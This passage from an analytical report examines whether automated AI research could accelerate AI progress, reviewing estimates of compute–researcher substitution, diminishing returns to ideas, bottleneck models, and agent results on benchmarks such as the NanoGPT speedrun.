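This contrast remained in several checks. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. Leaving out 2024, when AI tools might already have helped with research, gives 2.64 and −0.13. Something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, might also affect both wages and compute purchases. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu isolate the price changes that come from local wage levels, and get 2.77 and 0.13.

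Calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline estimate from above 1 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper calls this qualitatively similar, but the estimate has crossed the threshold at 1, so the check is less reassuring than that description suggests. The estimate is still too close to 1 to rule out a value of 1 or slightly more.

The biggest weakness is the measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute every year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. They acknowledge that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

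In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so it adds no information once the regression controls for training compute, as the near-frontier version does. Only the number of staff is left to respond to prices. The estimate near zero therefore means that the number of staff had little relation to relative prices after allowing for the size of training runs. This is a legitimate way to estimate σ if the ratio of research to training compute really was constant, but the result could be very different if it varied.

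The baseline has a related problem because it measures how training compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper. Companies may have enlarged their training runs because larger models worked better and investors would pay for them, rather than because compute could replace researchers. That would push the estimate upwards.

The other data are also rough. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. For years without a major model, Whitfill and Wu repeat the previous year's training compute. They also have to guess which chips each company used. They report 27 observations, although the years they list for the four companies add up to 25. The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because there are so few companies and because prices, staff and training runs all follow strong trends.

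Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the answer. I would give these numbers little weight as evidence for either side.

Even so, later work by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu when naming experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity more directly.

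### How companies divide their compute

Better figures on spending show how doubtful the one-third ratio is. In October 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had used its compute in 2024. According to press reports of investor documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion as that year's share of research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Josh You assumed the period was two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so he combined the two into $5 billion for research and development.

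You then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced around that time. For GPT-4.5, the estimate multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and an hourly price of $1.50 to $3 per chip. The estimates for all the final runs added up to only about $500 million. So if the reported figures are right, most of the $3 billion for "training" went to something other than the final runs, and the ratio of one to three doesn't compare experiments with final runs.

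Denain and Wu extended the comparison to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The last column follows from their percentages.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs | Other spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
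| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

With Whitfill and Wu's ratio, the last column would show 33 cents for every company. An error of constant size would not affect their estimates, which also allow for lasting differences between companies. But a change in the ratio over time could distort them, and the ratio probably has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025. Yet another Epoch AI article reported that GPT-5, released that year, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

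The spending shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without that family of models the share falls to about 12 per cent. Not all the remaining money goes to experiments, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or wait between runs.

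Large experimental budgets don't reveal the elasticity either. A company might spend heavily on experiments because nothing can replace them, or because chips are a cheap replacement for staff. But the way a company divides its compute limits what it could gain by moving chips around. If final runs take a tenth of its research and development compute, cancelling them would give its other research and development only about 11 per cent more compute. Customers use much more compute. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, so taking every chip away from customers would roughly double its research compute, but only once, and would cost it most of its revenue.

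Buying more chips is the other way to raise the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Every new chip helps if compute itself is scarce, but if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, a company gains only when its experimental compute grows faster than the compute used in its largest training runs.

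## The view that harder ideas and slow research steps hold progress back

Even with plenty of chips, AI research could slow down for two reasons. Each improvement may take more work than the one before, so a research team would have to keep growing just to maintain its pace. Some steps in research may also stay slow however fast the others become, and a larger workforce may do little to speed them up.

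### Why economists think ideas get harder to find

In many models of economic growth, a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, so more researchers mean faster growth. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the United States didn't fit these models. Growth in income per person had been roughly stable since 1870, while research effort had grown enormously, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues recount in a 2017 working paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* A positive β in the idea production function, which means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, would explain this.

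Bloom and colleagues test this in the working paper by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so it reflects spending on equipment as well as people. In Clancy's example, from an OECD review also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If spending and salaries both quadruple over the next 50 years, it still has 1,000.

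The best-known result is about computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, or grown around 35 per cent a year. In the published version of their paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The working paper reports declines in almost every other area it covers. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms in the sample. For the whole US economy, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

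Most of the 41-fold decline comes from the rise in research effort, which grew 23-fold while the growth rate of productivity fell by less than half. The decline would therefore appear in the data even if much of the extra research had nothing to do with productivity.

The chip result implies a high return to research. Transistor density grew about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew about 7 per cent, so the return, r, was about 5. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41 per cent a year by effort growth of 5.15 per cent and get 0.27. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, yet the return for chips was almost 20 times the return for the whole economy. The feedback depends on how much harder ideas become to find with each improvement.

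### What economists still dispute

Clancy finds that economists largely agree that, with few exceptions, a technology keeps improving at the same percentage rate only if research effort keeps growing. They disagree about whether this means ideas are getting harder to find.

US corn yields, for example, rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant. Because yields started at about 100 bushels and ended at about 150, growth slowed from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, ideas got harder to find, because the same effort produced slower percentage growth. Critics reply that the same effort still produced the same number of extra bushels.

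This dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, because the idea production function covers both cases. If constant effort produces constant absolute gains, which critics regard as no slowdown, then β is 1. If λ is also 1, then r is exactly 1, which is the borderline case for an explosion.

Critics also object to studying one technology at a time. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, such as cars replacing horses, so diminishing returns within each kind may not matter much. Bloom and colleagues' health data partly address this objection, because they count years of life saved across successive kinds of treatment, and each year saved still took more and more research. Their data on firms also cover new products, and other economists have found the same pattern in China and Germany. But sales and profits can change for reasons unrelated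 to research, such as entry into a larger market.

The cause of the decline is uncertain too. Each proportional improvement may be inherently harder than the last. But Clancy lists possible institutional causes, including an ageing scientific workforce, companies' retreat from basic science and pressure on scientists to collect citations. If these explain much of the decline, the historical figures may understate what automated research could achieve, because AI systems need not have the same problems.

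### Returns to research in software and AI

Chips and crops are only indirect evidence about AI software, but Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. Their simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is the same as dividing the doubling time of effort by the doubling time of efficiency. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months, so r is about 1.45.

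This shortcut can mislead if efficiency and effort have not been growing exponentially for long. Erdil and colleagues therefore also fitted the idea production function itself, allowing for random variation. The table compares the two methods. The ranges in the last column contain the true value with 90 per cent probability if the model is right.

| Field | Measure of research effort | r from simple division | r from fitted equation | Uncertainty |
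|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a standard way to optimise) | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
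| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The fitted value for the US economy assumes that more research speeds up productivity growth. The data alone can't rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, had no effect (p = 0.13). Effort and productivity rose together so closely that 66 years of data contain roughly as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

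The chess data are the best of the set, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. They also show that simple division can badly overestimate r. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year while testing grew 23 per cent, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. The fitted equation gives an r of 0.83, which implies that efficiency was growing faster than this amount of testing could support for long. At that value, testing that grows 23 per cent a year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent.

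Even this estimate is not far enough below 1 to rule out a value of 1 or slightly more. It also measures effort in computer tests, so it is closer to a return to experiments than to a return to researchers.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the total improvement over the period. They started from very weak assumptions, which allowed r to be anywhere from about 0.03 to 37.5, and updated them using that figure. This narrowed the range a lot, but one observation isn't enough to test whether the equation suits the field. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and these programs have little in common with a large neural network.

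Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, but they argue that the true return for AI, r, is higher. Training efficiency leaves out gains from improving a model after its main training run and from running it faster. They think counting these gains could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. They also made a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, because the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28 per cent a year while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7 per cent. They warn readers to take this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

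The same estimate of r can end up above or below 1, depending on how it is adjusted. If r is 1.4 in computer vision, doubling it to include new capabilities gives 2.8. Halving it to allow for a fixed supply of chips, as Eth and Davidson did with their own range, gives 0.7. Both adjustments are reasonable, but their sizes are largely guesswork.

The estimate of r depends just as much on which researchers are counted. If efficiency doubles every nine months, r is above 1 when the number of relevant researchers doubles more slowly than that, and below 1 when it doubles faster. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow group, such as people working on the most advanced systems, can grow much faster than a whole field because it starts small. Counting only these researchers may therefore give an r below 1, even though the same efficiency data give 1.4 when all authors are counted.

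### When the slowest step sets the pace

Even if ideas never got harder to find, research could still depend on steps that AI can't speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the project. For the median scientific field, Jones uses a bottleneck strength equivalent to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

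A hypothetical project takes three months and costs $300,000. Machines do one month of the work for $100,000, and people do the other two months for $200,000. If AI made the machine work instant and free, the project would take two months. The laboratory could also spend the $100,000 it saved on hiring 1.5 times as many people, who would finish the human work in 1.33 months. Research would then be 2.25 times as fast for the same money, and further improvements in the machines could not make it any faster.

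If AI also does half of the people's work instantly, only one month and $100,000 of human work remain. Spending the whole budget on this work triples the staff and cuts the project to a third of a month, so research is nine times as fast.

The table uses Jones's formula to show how many times faster research becomes in this example if AI takes over more of the tasks that people do and the machines also become more productive. It assumes that machines did half of the tasks at the start.

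| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 1,000 times as productive | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 133 | 225 |
| 100% | 22 | 2,250 | none |

When people still do half of their old tasks, making the machines 1,000 times as productive instead of 10 times only doubles the pace of research. Extending AI from 50 to 90 per cent of the tasks more than doubles it, even with machines only 10 times as productive. In this model, what Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not speed up research tenfold if people still had to do more than about half of their current tasks.

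These results depend heavily on the elasticity. Jones's value comes from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields. That study compared teams of different people, so it is indirect evidence about how machines and people combine. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used US patent applications between 1968 and 2019 to estimate an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and researchers. If the elasticity between tasks were 0.75, the ceiling in the first row of the table would rise from 2.25 to about 5, and the ceiling with half the tasks automated would rise from 9 to 81.

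Jones also argues from past examples. A computer can do a calculation on a large data set in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made one important part of drug research far more productive without a similar effect on drug research as a whole. These are convincing examples of bottlenecks limiting the effect of large gains at a few tasks, but they can't show what would happen if AI took over most of the tasks.

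Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and much less in fields with many experiments, such as drug development. AI research is in between, because most of the work happens on a computer but a large training run can take months. Unless AI systems find a quicker way to test ideas, faster coding won't shorten the training runs, only the rest of the project.

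### Backlogs in today's science

There are some signs that AI is already moving the bottleneck in other fields. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Many also wanted better ways to check what AI produces.

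The bottleneck model would predict this if AI made it easier to come up with hypotheses than to test them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similarly uneven pattern in more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when discovery hasn't slowed. A laboratory that used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight might now think of 20 and test ten. Its backlog would then grow by ten hypotheses a month instead of two, but it would also be testing 25 per cent more hypotheses and could choose them from a longer list.

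The time savings are also the scientists' own estimates, and they are modest compared with the speed-ups in the table. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, so output would rise by about 21 per cent if the saved time is as useful as the rest. The survey covers many fields, so it is better evidence that bottlenecks move than of how much they slow AI research, where a computer can often run the tests.

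### More effort can outweigh harder ideas

Progress can speed up even as productivity per researcher falls, because its pace depends on productivity multiplied by research effort. For chips, effort grew just fast enough to keep improvement steady. AI could make effort grow much faster than that, since a company can copy a trained model onto new chips in far less time than it takes to educate a scientist. Faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner, but the growth in effort could more than make up for this.

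Algorithmic efficiency can keep growing even if r is below 1, as long as the number of chips keeps growing. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the workforce grows in proportion to the number of chips and to algorithmic efficiency. Under the idea production function, efficiency eventually grows r/(1−r) times as fast as the number of chips.

For example, suppose the company's stock of chips for running AI researchers grows 2.5-fold a year. If r is 0.5, efficiency eventually grows 2.5-fold a year as well, compared with about 1.6-fold if better software did not allow the chips to run more AI researchers. If r is 0.8, it eventually grows 39-fold a year, compared with about 2.1-fold. Neither case would be self-sustaining acceleration, because progress would slow down if the company stopped adding chips.

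The calculation assumes that extra AI researchers can help with every part of the work, but according to the bottleneck argument, they can't. In Benjamin Jones's example, if people still have to do half of their old tasks, each dollar of research spending buys at most nine times as much progress, however many AI researchers the company runs. To exceed that limit, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks or find a way to do without them.

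## What more computing power buys in the search for ideas

A slow testing step limits research less if each discovery needs fewer tests. Researchers can use more computing power to run extra tests, and also to train models that better predict which tests are worth running.

### Better predictions and the hit rate

In their chapter *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe research as a search among combinations. Most new methods combine known parts, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Researchers can test only a small share of them, so they gain a lot from knowing which ones to try.

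Suppose a team knows 30 possible changes to a training method and wants sets of three that work well together, of which there are 4,060 possible sets. If 1 per cent of them are useful and the team tests 100 a month at random, it finds about one useful set a month. If the team instead uses a model's predictions to choose which sets to test, and 5 per cent of those are useful, it finds five a month, as many as random testing would find with five times the chips. At that rate, the 40 or so useful sets run out in eight months instead of more than three years.

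The chapter models research productivity by multiplying productivity at four stages: choosing questions, having ideas, designing candidates and testing them. A tenfold gain at one stage therefore raises the total tenfold. This is more optimistic than Benjamin Jones's formula, in which the slow steps limit the total gain. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl do expect human judgement to remain indispensable where data are sparse, but they assume this rather than show it.

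In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the gain per experiment directly. They gave AI models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

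The result is a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so on these tasks it needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best expert. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Better prediction seems to explain only part of the recent rise in the compute multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random noise allows. But predictions have improved slowly and steadily since 2023, while the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Much of the recent rise probably comes from something else,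 such as better choices about what to try next.

More thinking by the same model may help too. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but cost 53 per cent more in total. The interval around the 1.38 estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero.

Each task has a quick and reliable score, which makes the models look better than they would on tasks without one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts had worked on the easier version, in which the scoring method was visible.

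None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human submissions did either, so we can conclude little from this about whether AI is less inventive than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to produce an invention.

### How deep learning changes the role of capital

If research relies more on computing power, the supply of ideas can grow faster than the supply of researchers. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, work out what this would mean for economic growth. Their model extends the idea production function by separating research capital, such as computers, from researchers. Let κ be the elasticity of new ideas with respect to capital and ℓ the elasticity with respect to researchers. In the long run, ideas grow at the rate:

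g = n · (κ + ℓ)/(β − κ)

Here n is population growth, β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find, and κ must be smaller than β. Capital appears twice because it helps produce ideas and because the resulting growth funds more capital. With β at 0.5 and ℓ at 0.4, raising κ from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the growth rate of ideas, from n to 2n.

Besiroglu and colleagues collected the training compute and performance of 151 image-recognition and object-detection models published between 2012 and 2021 to estimate the elasticities. They estimated the skill of each research team from its members' publication records. Their results imply that a firm doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research. If deep learning spread through all US research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it has on average over the past 70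 years.

The study supports the weak claim that more compute brings more ideas, but its compute figures are for training the published models, so a team that got a better result just by training a larger network may look like it had a better idea. The result also supports the idea of a software explosion less than it might seem to, because if capital accounts for more of the return to research, extra AI researchers on the same chips account for less.

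### The NanoGPT record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing work made it another 3 times as fast, and inventions another 1.6 times. The best-known invention is Muon, a rule for adjusting the network's numbers during training, which cut the time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions, because contestants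 had caught up with published research.

Progress on the NanoGPT speedrun record came in bursts. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth within three months. By May 2026 the steps were small. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students went through dozens of failed experiments to cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

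AI systems were late to contribute. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that the leading models of 2025 struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. By April 2026, four records had been credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but they resembled recent human records. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts preceded them.

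### What agents find as spending rises

METR (July 2026) used the speedrun to compare how much progress people and AI agents make for the same money. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less than people on larger ones.

METR first estimated how much human work the records took. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six of their records, which brought a total gain of 9.8 per cent. METR then used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, and scaled these estimates up to match the contestants' answers. On this estimate, each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

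The hours required hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β close to zero over that range. METR doubts that β would stay this low over a wider range. The hours are rough estimates, and they leave out research done elsewhere that contestants borrowed.

METR then had agents based on six models start from the March 2026 record. Each agent had five days, access to 32 H100 chips, and up to $10,000 to spend on running its model and on experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which correspond to horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4 per cent.

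The newer models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 would add only about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's, and described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

The horizons depend heavily on how much a 1 per cent gain is estimated to cost people. Raising that estimate from $2,500 to $10,000 puts Opus 4.8's horizon at $14,400, and lowering it to $1,000 puts the horizon at $120. The agents also used chips wastefully. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, while the two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

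The test left out the strongest models then available, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out. The AI company Prime Intellect ran many of these on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and mainly rewards better optimisers. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a first attempt in May, in which two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours on some 10,000 runs. One got the count down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

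People, working alone or with AI, then lowered the claimed record to 2,600 steps. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 longer runs by 18 models, which started from 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The table shows the best run from each of four models.

| Model | Steps after one day | Final steps | Length of run | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
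| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over roughly the next week, so its progress slowed but did not stop. It got as far in one day as Opus 4.8 did in three, so for this kind of search, using a better model helped more than running a weaker one for extra days. The comparison is noisy, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

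Most models came up with similar ideas, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The best models repeated experiments with borderline results, retested failed ideas after the training recipe had changed, and removed changes that no longer helped. These habits raise a model's success rate without requiring deeper insight. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a bug in their own code.

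An agent can also waste money by searching for too long. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), which tests research on training data, an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet 5 raised a model's score from 4.5 to 7.9 per cent for $75. It then spent another $82 without finding anything better, and ended with an official score of 5.6 per cent.

### Why the gains may run out

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of ideas that nobody has found yet is:

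h · e^(−a·x − p·y) + (1−h) · e^(−p·y)

Here h is the share of ideas that agents can find, x is spending on agents, and y is spending on people. The constants a and p give the speeds at which agents and people, respectively, find ideas. The first term covers ideas that both agents and people can find, and the second covers ideas that only people can find.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 per cent of the ideas and searches ten times as fast as people for the same money, with a = 1 and p = 0.1 per $1,000. The table shows the share of all ideas found.

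| Total spending | Agent only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

The agent outperforms people until spending reaches about $3,400, its expenditure horizon. The best plan is to spend the first $1,350 on the agent and everything after that on people. Running the agent a second time adds little, because it goes after the same ideas. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a matching pattern in everyday use, where agents can do most tasks either more cheaply than people or not at all.

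In this model, a new AI system produces a one-time jump in progress rather than a lasting speed-up. The feedback can sustain itself only if each generation finds enough improvements to make the next generation's reach grow by more than its own did. That depends on how many ideas lie just beyond the current system's reach, which nobody has measured.

The NanoGPT results broadly fit the model, since agents improved quickly at first and weaker ones soon stopped improving. But the better agents' gains tapered off more gradually than the formula predicts. In the table, the agent gains almost nothing between $5,000 and $10,000, whereas METR's newer models kept gaining with each doubling and Fable 5 was still improving after a week. One reason may be that ideas depend on one another. Prime Intellect saw changes that had failed earlier become useful once others were in place, so a discovery can make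 new ideas workable. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they left this out.

### AlphaEvolve and the full loop

A better algorithm speeds up AI progress only when a developer puts it to use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported an early case of this. Its AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to write and improve programs, which it tests automatically. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one of the core calculations in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of later Gemini models by 1 per cent.

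The two percentages imply that the calculation took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1 per cent gain is also small compared with the usual pace of progress. Erdil and colleagues found that efficiency in computer vision doubles every nine months, and at that rate it rises by 1 per cent in about four days. The saving in labour may matter more, since Google DeepMind said that such work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

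A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses. The system had proposed a circuit that went into the company's next AI chips. In two days, it had found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind chose which successes to publish, and it reported no costs, failures or newer figure for Gemini's training. The examples show that the loop now involves hardware as well as software, but not how strong it is.

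### Where discovery has sped up

If AI has made the search for ideas much more productive, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR looked for a speedup in public records up to mid-August 2026 and found the clearest change in software vulnerabilities. The last column of the table shows the counts as yearly rates.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
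|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Many of the newly found vulnerabilities are minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 were of low severity. Across all software, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed rose 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have exploited rose only 10 per cent. Exploitation can lag behind discovery, so that gap may narrow.

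METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, but this was less certain. Mathematicians posted 743 new papers in combinatorics in July, compared with 377 in January, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had also helped settle three questions on well-known lists of open problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which a mathematician and Anthropic's Claude disproved by finding a counterexample.

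None of the seven optimisation series showed a clear acceleration. They cover NanoGPT, a similar contest in image recognition, text compression, the chess program Stockfish, two measures of progress in mixed-integer programming (a method used in planning and scheduling), and the amount of computation theoretically needed to multiply matrices. Stockfish, for example, has improved at about the same rate since 2013.

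METR suggests that people may have spent more on AI in some fields than in others. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which is 10,000 times the spending limit for one of METR's NanoGPT runs. But spending probably isn't the whole explanation, because returns in the speedrun fell so quickly. Vulnerability hunters can move to another program when they stop finding bugs in one, and mathematicians have thousands of open problems, but the NanoGPT speedrun has only one target, which people have been working on for two years.

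Another possibility is that some problems suit AI better. It helps if results are easy to check, as when a computer can confirm that an attack works or that a formal proof is valid. But easy checking can't be enough, because changes to Stockfish are also easy to test automatically, and its progress has not sped up.

Companies rarely publish their best AI training methods, so secrecy could hide progress there. OpenAI has reported that one of its models ran a training process that made generating text over 15 per cent more efficient. Anthropic also limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps develop frontier language models, which may hold back public records. Secrecy is a poor explanation for chess and text compression, where people have little reason to hide a record.

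The last explanation is uneven data, and it deserves more weight than the others. A count of vulnerabilities rises with every find, however minor, while an optimisation series rises only by the size of the improvement. Some of the seven series also change too rarely to reveal a recent acceleration; the text-compression record, for instance, last changed in October 2023. METR's results therefore show that AI has greatly increased the number of discoveries in some fields, but they are weaker evidence that it has left optimisation unchanged.

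### Whether the mathematical results bear on training AI

The mathematical results in METR's survey have little direct bearing on how companies train AI. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when a set of polynomial equations can be run in reverse, while training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. AI has found better ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes, as METR notes, but every record for the theoretical number of operations needed still comes from a human proof.

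The mathematical results are more useful as evidence of how hard a problem AI can solve. In the spring of 2026, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". That description doesn't fit the Jacobian conjecture, which Stephen Smale put on a 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. A comparable result in AI research would be harder to get, because testing a new training method requires training runs that take chips and time, whereas a proof checker can settle whether a mathematical argument is correct.

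## Whether the best ideas can be found only with large runs or new data

The NanoGPT speedrun tests ideas in small, cheap training runs. If the most valuable ideas show little benefit at that size, this kind of search could miss them. Even a company that found them would gain little until it could afford larger runs, so ideas and scaling would depend on each other. Similarly, if progress comes mostly from better training data, it can continue only while people or AI systems can supply that data.

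### How the gains from past ideas grew with scale

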